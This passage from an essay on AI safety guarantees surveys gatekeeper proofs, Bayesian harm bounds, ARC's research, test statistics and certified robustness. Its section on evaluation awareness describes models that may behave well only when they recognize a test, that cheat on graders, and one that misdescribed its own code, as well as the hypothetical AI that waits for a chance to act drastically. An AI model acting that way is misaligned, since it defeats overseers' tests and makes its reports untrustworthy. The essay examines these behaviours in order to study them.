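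The network proposes to open the valve for four minutes and then close it for four. As its proof, it lists the lowest and highest possible level after each minute:

| Minute | Valve | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 49 | 51 |
| 2 | open | 58 | 62 |
| 3 | open | 67 | 73 |
| 4 | open | 76 | 84 |
| 5 | closed | 70 | 80 |
| 6 | closed | 64 | 76 |
| 7 | closed | 58 | 72 |
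| 8 | closed | 52 | 68 |

The gatekeeper checks that each line follows from the one before and keeps the level between 10 and 90, then accepts the plan. If the network's plan keeps the valve open for a fifth minute, the level could be anywhere from 85 to 95. The gatekeeper rejects that plan because there is no valid proof that the level stays below 90, even though the real level might have stopped at 88.

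The gatekeeper never examines the network, so it would accept or reject the same plan and proof even if they came from a badly trained network or a random number generator. A network that generalizes poorly will have more of its plans rejected, which makes it less useful but doesn't let an unsafe plan through. But rejecting a plan is not always safe, because with the valve closed this tank could drop below 10 litres in little more than five minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can take over, since some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off.

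Finding a proof is much harder for a system like a power grid, but a neural network can help without anyone having to trust it. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such methods, describes one way in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). A network searches for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. One kind is a formula for a quantity that falls at every step, as a marble's energy does as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one, and a false certificate fails the check.

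The physicist Max Tegmark suggests replacing the network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced ordinary code to do the same job. His team then used a verification tool to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The proof is much stronger than a generalization bound, but it applies to the code instead of the network, and Tegmark acknowledges that adding numbers is a toy example.

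### When the world model has to generalize

The proof about the tank depends on the valve adding no more than 11 litres a minute. Suppose an engineer measured the flow during the day, but higher water pressure at night raises it to 13. The approved plan then brings the tank to 92 litres. The proof is still valid and the gatekeeper has worked correctly, but the world model was wrong. This is distribution shift again, now affecting the world model instead of the controller.

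How much this matters depends on the task. For translating a program from one programming language to another, the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, which people can write down. But Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model by hand for an AI that deals directly with people, the economy or an ecosystem. A machine would have to learn that model from data, and they warn that many learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations".

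A tight generalization bound would limit the learned model's average error on plans like those in its training data, but not its error on the plans the AI chooses to submit. Suppose the model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand, and the AI has a goal that no safe plan can achieve. If the AI searches until it finds a plan that achieves the goal and passes the check, that plan will be a dangerous one that the model wrongly approved. Similarly, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained model's error on its training data, because the model was chosen using that data.

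Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to doubts about the world model. One is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step independently has a probability ε of failing, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 99.9% when ε is one in a million but only 37% when ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to establish ε, and for a learned model that again means showing how well it generalizes.

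They also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the AI is running, and switching to the backup system if any appear. They add that a good world model may be simpler than the AI it is used to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, though that doesn't make them true.

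Specifying real-world safety is a separate difficulty. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can precisely define harms such as misinformation. That objection would stand even if learning theory had fully explained generalization.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

One way to use an uncertain world model is to consider many possible models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of how likely an action is to do harm, the other members can pull the average below the correct estimate. The highest estimate is a safe upper limit, because the correct one cannot exceed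 it. But a large committee will probably include someone who expects disaster from every action, so Bengio and colleagues ignore theories that the evidence has made very implausible.

Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, theories that predicted them well gain probability and the others lose it. The result is called the posterior probability. The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

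true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely lower its probability by much. For instance, the chance that this probability ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 5%. The true theory is therefore likely to remain among those kept.

Suppose there are three theories, which all started with the same probability:

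| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

A guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires α to be below 1.67%. Theory C is then included, and the bound on harm is 60%. If 90% is enough, α can be 3%, which excludes C and reduces the bound to 2%. The average over all three theories is about 1.5% in both cases. A small change in the required confidence can therefore determine whether the AI may act.

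Unlike a classical generalization bound, this theorem allows old and new data to come from different distributions, so it covers changing circumstances and data that depend on the AI's own actions. But it assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. It can handle distribution shift only because one of the candidates already describes the shift correctly.

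Two simpler theorems in the paper have more familiar weaknesses. One assumes that the data are independent draws from a single distribution. It guarantees a valid limit on harm once there is enough data, but doesn't specify how much is enough. The other drops that assumption, but its bound involves dividing by δ times the true theory's prior probability. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, this multiplies the bound by 20,000. Bengio and colleagues point out that the bound can be much larger than 1, which would make it vacuous.

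The researchers tested the main theorem in a simulated game with 1,024 candidate theories. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times and earned a reward each time, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to zero, as the theorem requires for high confidence, there were few explosions, but only because the method rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, the method usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. They list excessive caution as an open problem.

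A computer can calculate the probabilities of 1,024 theories exactly, but not those of every plausible theory of the real world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate these probabilities. The theorems have no term for the network's errors, which might be largest in unfamiliar situations. The agent proposing the actions might also learn to exploit these errors. The proof itself does not depend on the failed theory, but applying it in a realistic setting would still require knowing that a trained network generalizes.

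### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

The real world is probably more complicated than any theory an AI could consider, so the true theory may not be among those it considers. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, mathematical alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for dealing with this problem. Kosoy developed the framework with Alex Appel, and their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to a problem that "plagues Bayesianism".

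An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero but leave the other digits open. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description, and the agent prepares for the worst of them. The agent can therefore use the zeros without a theory of the other digits. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's work as one way to include people in a world model without predicting exactly what they will do. The verifier would have to show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in a set.

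Kosoy's wider aim is a mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Many of its theorems are regret bounds. An agent's regret is how far its total score falls short of what it would have scored by following the best strategy from the start. If its regret over 10,000 decisions is at most 100 points, it loses at most 0.01 points per decision on average. Unlike classical generalization bounds, regret bounds account for the mistakes an agent makes while learning and can cover agents whose actions affect what they see next.

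But a low average loss can hide one disastrous decision. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo, among the subject's basic concepts. An agent cannot safely learn about traps by trial and error, so its designers have to assume there are none or give it enough knowledge to avoid them.

Like the classical theory, this research proves results about whole classes of hypotheses. But the failed bounds were about trained networks, while Kosoy's theorems are about idealized agents. The poor record of deep-learning theory is therefore not direct evidence against Kosoy's theorems, though it is relevant to whether anyone can apply them to neural networks. Kosoy has been optimistic about this, and thought a fairly good theory of deep learning was more likely than not within a decade.

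The theory is still developing. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), with Appel as first author, extends a very general theory of regret to infra-Bayesian hypotheses, though with slightly looser bounds. Kosoy now leads a small group called CORAL and pursues the same research as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. The group is short of money, and Kosoy's request on the funding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing.

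### ARC's heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), by contrast, studies the networks themselves. It wants to estimate how often a particular network would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to show up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if it has three separate properties. Suppose each property occurs once in a million outputs, and researchers can tell from the network's structure that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

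10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

Real networks are much more complicated, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand their structure. It wants one algorithm to find an explanation, possibly as large as the network and just as hard to read, and a second algorithm to calculate estimates from it. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that makes these estimates at least as accurate as random testing in similar computing time. With enough time for 10,000 tests, for example, the typical error should be no more than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the network's outputs. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires it to work for many related questions chosen at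 random.

The estimates also have to follow from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network almost always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's algorithm would treat those hundred inputs as exceptions and keep its estimate near 0 until it found an explanation for the 1s. The explanation for a pattern can also show where the pattern will stop, so this approach may be useful even though it seems perverse.

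Unlike classical bounds, ARC's method analyses one network with known weights, on inputs that the researchers specify, and aims for accurate estimates instead of guarantees. Neither the random-label experiments nor the failure of uniform convergence rules out such a method. However, the record of learning theory gives more reason to doubt ARC's program than to doubt the others, because ARC hopes to explain what theorists have failed to explain for decades.

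Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, sets out two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computer program does has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, so a similar search might find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50%. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses how hard such a search could be. Its case for hope is that people could have raised similar objections to training itself. For example, a network has too few parameters to memorize "apples fall" and "pears fall" as separate facts, but training still finds a more compact way to store them.

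ARC hopes that, if both bets succeed, it can predict when a network will stop working under distribution shift. Christiano's example is a model that gives truthful answers only when its inputs appear to come from training. A generalization bound could not reveal this behavior.

So far, ARC's results are about much simpler objects than language models. It has algorithms that match random testing on certain problems about random geometric shapes, logical formulas and tables of numbers. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates for untrained networks with random weights. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is much faster than learning theorists discovered the limits of their bounds.

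### Public funding in Britain

The UK government's AI Security Institute also supports alignment research through its Alignment Project, which published a list of research areas in learning theory in August 2025. David Africa includes the list among his work. So at least one public funder has not given up on the subject, though the list sets out areas to study and does not yet provide results.

Guaranteed safe AI has received much more public money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and is now a technical adviser. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

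Ammann, the current director, says the plan has changed because AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialized AI systems to use its mathematical tools. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, so ARIA cancelled this work and moved the money to the tools themselves. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion.

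The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity and will end in 2027. The change makes the problem smaller for now, since people can specify the rules of a computer program far more exactly than those of a hospital or an economy, but ARIA did not make it out of doubt about learned world models. Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, which would require models of physical and human behaviour. Some of those models would probably have to be learned from data.

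## Does testing avoid the problem that defeated the bounds?

Anyone who learns such a model from data has to measure its accuracy, usually with a held-out test. Engineers checked neural networks this way throughout the decades when the bounds were vacuous. Testing avoids the problem that made the classical bounds vacuous, because a test's precision doesn't depend on the size of the hypothesis class. But a test is informative only if its examples resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and even a very large test cannot rule out rare disasters.

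### A tight bound from 10,000 test examples

Test examples play no part in choosing the network, so |H| is 1 and the finite-class formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a single function. With n test examples and 95% confidence,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln 20 / 2n )

For 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 8% of the test examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most about 9.2%. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the margin is the same whether the network has a thousand or 70 billion.

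This is why practitioners could do without generalization theory. They mostly wanted to know whether a network worked and which of two networks worked better, and a few thousand labelled examples were enough for both. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.5 million.

The 1.2-point margin applies to one model that nobody changes after seeing the result. If a team tests 1,000 finished networks on the same examples and keeps the best, the finite-class formula applies again with |H| = 1,000, and the margin grows to 2.2 points. For a million networks it is only 2.9 points. The calculation no longer holds if the team repeatedly adjusts a network after seeing its score and tests it again, because the later networks then depend on the test set, much as any trained network depends on its training set.

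A public test set can also stop being held out without anyone tuning a model on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening to BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Answers appear in academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, and a model taking the test can come across them in its search results.

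### No failures in 10,000 tests

A margin of 1.2 points is good enough for sorting photographs. But safety often depends on avoiding failures that should almost never happen, and a tester hopes to see none of them.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, each of which checks for some dangerous action. Hoeffding's inequality allows a failure rate of 1.2%, but that is needlessly loose because the inequality has to cover error rates near 50%, where chance matters most. A direct calculation does better. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

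p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes all of 10,000 tests, the statistical rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. A model with exactly that rate would pass all the tests about one time in twenty.

A perfect record on 10,000 tests is therefore compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The real rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Whether 300,000 failures would be tolerable depends on how much harm each one does, and a wrong cooking time does far less than working instructions for a weapon. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure.

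Testing still needs far less data than the bounds do. To guarantee less than one failure in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean tests, whatever the size of the network. The compression bound for an 8,000-bit network requires 5.5 billion error-free training examples. A company can run 3 million short automated tests. But guaranteeing less than one failure in a billion takes about 3 billion tests, which is impractical for an agent that works for hours at a time. Theory-first researchers therefore have a point when they say that nobody can establish very low failure rates by counting clean tests.

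### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The margin of 1.2 points and the rule of three both assume that the tests are independent random draws from the conditions of use. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined how badly this assumption can fail even when people try hard to satisfy it. By then, researchers had been developing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht's team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as it could.

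For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source, and had workers on the same online marketplace check the labels under the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team took the role of the original labellers and produced 2,000 images. All the classifiers did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

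| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Bad luck in the choice of images cannot account for this. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point either way, and even the 99.99% margin is only about two. Newer classifiers also tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, a decade of tuning on the old test sets, because newer classifiers had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning and so should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one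 for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

The remaining explanation is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest photographs they had collected. They concluded that the new test sets were slightly harder than the originals, although they had done their best to prevent any difference.

The 95% interval for PNASNet on the original images ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, and its score on the new images was ten points below that range. The interval was calculated correctly, but it applied only to photographs from the original distribution, which nobody could define precisely enough to sample from again. The new photographs became ImageNet-V2, the collection that Göring and colleagues later used. Moving a system to another hospital or country would usually change the data far more than collecting these new photographs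 did.

The rankings held up much better than the scores. The drop was even regular enough to fit a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For ResNet-152 this gives 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. So the old test was still a good guide to which classifier was better, which is what most practitioners used it for. But a company deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs the failure rate itself, which the old test got wrong by more than ten points.

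### Right once or right every time

Current language models show a different weakness in the usual way of testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. Given several chances, they reached 100%, so they could solve these problems, but not reliably. The weakest model scored 80 points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had several chances.

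Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam from questions that at least one of five recent models had already answered wrongly, so the 85.8% figure does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. Of the remaining mistakes, 73% involved visual perception. The exam is good evidence that a model can pass a question once and fail it, or a near copy of it, the next time.

This limits what a tester can conclude from a pass. If a model refuses a particular dangerous request once, that is almost no evidence about whether it will refuse the next time. Even four refusals in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that complies 53% of the time, because such a model would refuse all four times with probability 0.47⁴, or about 5%.

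Repeating questions does not make up for having too few of them. Suppose a tester runs 100 different questions 100 times each and sees no failures. That makes 10,000 tests, but only 100 independent draws from the conditions of use. By the rule of three, the model could still regularly fail in up to about 3% of the situations that users create, a hundred times the limit for 10,000 separate questions.

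### When a model recognizes the test

The new ImageNet photographs differed from the old ones, but no classifier behaved differently because it was being tested, whereas a language model might. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that recent models often treat a situation as a test.

That can break the sampling assumption in a way that more tests won't fix. Imagine a model that never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. If it recognizes 95% of tests, then it will mistake about 500 of 10,000 tests for real use, and a tester should see about five failures. The measured rate is 0.05%, a twentieth of the real one. If the model recognizes every test, the tester will see no failures, however many tests they run. The upper limit given by the rule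 of three would keep falling as the tests accumulated, while the failure rate in use stayed at 1%.

It is less clear how closely real models resemble this one. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when watched.

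Merely stating that the agent was being tested did not significantly change its success rate. The objective the model inferred for the test mattered much more. Success rates moved substantially in one direction when Hsu and Arnesen stated the correct objective, and in the opposite direction when they stated a wrong one. The gap between tests and use was also largest for the models that most often described the objective wrongly.

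So on these tasks the tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is the less dangerous kind of mistake. This may not hold for every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that one of Anthropic's newest models took shortcuts much less often when its instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour, though peralice describes these results as very tentative. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its models recognize tests but gives almost no estimate of how much this changes their behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a test result for the effect.

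### What testers can do about it

People who favour experiments know about these problems and have several ways to reduce them. The most direct is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment, using traffic from OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's coding agent. This should come much closer to satisfying the sampling assumption than invented scenarios do, at least for work like that of OpenAI's staff. The forecast is less informative about use by customers with other purposes or by criminals.

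Testers can also look for faults deliberately instead of sampling requests at random. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 uses. A random sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including even one of that kind. A tester who suspects the problem can write twenty such requests and will almost certainly see the model fail. Tests chosen this way no longer measure how often the model fails in use, but they are much better at finding faults that someone can fix. The tester still has to think of the right kind of request, and theory can help with that.

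Knowledge of how a model works can make each test more informative. In the 2019 debate about proof-level guarantees, the sceptic of such guarantees hoped for tools that would show whether an AI was considering deception. Early versions now exist, and the Mythos 5.2 audit used them. An investigator with interpretability tools checked each transcript for internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, whether or not it mentioned this, and a judge scored how clearly that awareness affected a choice. A tester can then give less weight to good behaviour that seems to depend on that awareness. The method is limited by the accuracy of the tools, and nobody has a bound on how often they miss something.

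The empiricists' best answer to the rule of three is that serious failures rarely occur without milder ones. The rule treats each catastrophe as an isolated event. Suppose instead that a model has at least 100 mild failures for every catastrophic one of the same kind. If 10,000 tests show no failures, even mild ones, then mild failures happen at most 3 times in 10,000 and catastrophic ones at most 3 times in a million. The limit for a billion uses falls from 300,000 catastrophes to 3,000. If there are a million mild failures for every catastrophe, the limit falls to less than one.

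Anthropic has treated failures in tests as warnings of this sort. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because the company had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests, none of which was a catastrophe.

The same reasoning can make good results reassuring. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If small and large cheats have the same cause, this finding is good news about the large ones too. But testers have to notice the small cheats. When peralice first read some of the Fable 5.2 attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed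 wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

The ratio of mild to serious failures is also an assumption, and tests that have never produced a serious failure cannot measure it. The assumption is plausible for carelessness or for cheating on a grader, which a model can do on any scale. It is much less plausible for an AI that behaves well until it can do something drastic, because such an AI might produce no mild failures to count. This is the case that worried the supporters of proofs in 2019.

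## How have proofs fared on tasks closer to safety?

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every case in a defined set, including cases nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved results of this kind about trained image classifiers and human-written software. Both kinds of proof are closer to what proof-based safety programs propose than generalization bounds are, and both have been more successful. The usual problem is that they cover less than people need.

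### Certified robustness

Adversarial examples, slightly altered photographs that fool image classifiers, are a safety problem that researchers can state exactly. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size alters a network's answer for a given input.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

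h₁ = max(a + b, 0)

h₂ = max(a − b, 0)

The network answers "cat" if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1 in one case and by up to 0.3 in another.

| | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| b | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
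| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Score, according to the intervals | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| Score, in reality | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The method gets a lower bound on the score by subtracting the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁. For changes up to 0.1 the bound is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. This is positive, so a little arithmetic is enough to prove that the answer stays "cat" for infinitely many altered inputs. For changes up to 0.3 the method fails, although the real score never drops below 0.4. It fails because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs when a is 0.7, with the highest h₂, which occurs when a is 1.3, and a can't be both. The resulting interval is correct but too wide to be useful, much like a vacuous generalization bound.

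This bound is easy to repair, unlike the classical ones. If the verifier splits the range of a at 1 and checks 0.7 to 1 and 1 to 1.3 separately, the lowest score is 0.1 in each case, and the proof succeeds. Engineers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow.

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that a network could be trained so that its resistance to attack was provable. (Kolter also co-wrote the 2019 result against uniform convergence.) Their MNIST network provably misclassified at most 5.8% of test digits, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to a tenth of its range. Their method bounds each neuron with linear limits, which are tighter than plain intervals, but it was hard to apply to large networks.

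Randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so a clear majority can't suddenly disappear. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the size of change that the vote provably withstands as

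r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% gives 1.16.

The method works for a network of any size because it only needs the network's answers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in 2019 to certify 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of length 0.5. That was a major advance in scale, but a change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, shifts each number by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because the vote shares come from a random sample.

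Progress since then has been slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures how much an image has changed by adding up the changes to all its numbers. A 2020 method in its comparison certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a total change of 0.5, and 29.2% against a change of 3. If each number runs from 0 to 1, a change of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white. The 2020 method certifies only about 10%, no better than guessing, if the network has not trained on noisy images. The paper reports that its own method has higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and produces certificates nearly ten times as fast.

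### How large a network can people verify?

Other verifiers do work from the weights, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on networks ranging from a 13,000-parameter one for aircraft collision detection to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits with the kind of splitting that fixed the two-neuron proof.

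A network's size alone is a poor measure of how hard a proof is, since some of the VGG-16 tasks allow an attacker to change only one pixel. The vision transformers in the competition are a better guide to modern designs. They had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers made them shallow and narrow enough for proofs to be worth attempting. They correctly labelled about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks had passed 85% a decade earlier. Even VGG-16 has only about 1/500 as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter language model for which researchers have computed a generalization bound.

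The difficulty comes from the splitting. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the network is a linear formula. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90. Good verifiers rule out most of these without checking them individually, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No method can therefore be fast on every network unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. A single altered image is enough to show a violation, but a proof that none exists may have to be enormous.

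*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds on this result to argue that no certification procedure can approve every aligned system, reject every misaligned one, and always finish in reasonable time. It also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given property. Agarwal grants that this part does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their memory and numerical precision are finite.

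Agarwal's other argument overlooks verifiers that can inspect a system directly. It assumes that a verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, so misalignment can always go undetected on the inputs it hasn't tried. In the example, a program outputs 1 whenever its input is above a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Trying inputs may never distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a verifier that can read the program can see the number. Interval bound propagation similarly uses a network's weights to bound its outputs for infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

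The hardness results, like many of the limits on generalization bounds, concern worst cases. People can still build networks that are easy to verify, or accept a verifier that, like gatekeepers, sometimes rejects safe systems. But the results rule out a general-purpose tool that quickly determines whether any given trained network is safe.

For safety, the narrowness of the certified property is at least as serious a problem. A certificate covers one image and its close neighbours, and a photograph of the same dog from another angle is far outside any certified radius. The percentage of test images that can be certified is still a test result, so relying on it for new images assumes that they resemble the test images. A small change in pixel values is also unusually easy to define, and nobody has a comparable definition of a small change in the meaning of a request to a language model.

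### seL4 and CompCert

Proofs about ordinary software can cover much richer properties. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, which controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and processor. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), machine-checked proofs show that its code meets its specification and that it enforces confidentiality and integrity. CompCert translates programs written in C into processor instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

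The proofs took a great deal of work. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites the seL4 team's finding that it spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. CompCert has been in development for about 20 years.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of what such work achieves, feeding randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers. They found bugs in every compiler, including CompCert, but CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the verified part, although every other compiler had bugs in the corresponding part.

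seL4's proofs assume that the processor works as its documentation describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory that the kernel was supposed to protect. No proof about the kernel's code could have revealed it, and seL4's developers had to add a workaround. This is the same kind of failure as the bridge whose designer assumed steady forces. Still, a short list of assumptions told the developers where trouble could come from, and the verified code itself has an excellent record.

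People wrote both systems with proofs in mind and could change the code when a proof became awkward. Nobody can do that with the weights of a trained network, so the success of seL4 is better evidence for proofs about gatekeepers, which are ordinary software, than for proofs about the networks they guard.

### The 1979 attack on program proofs

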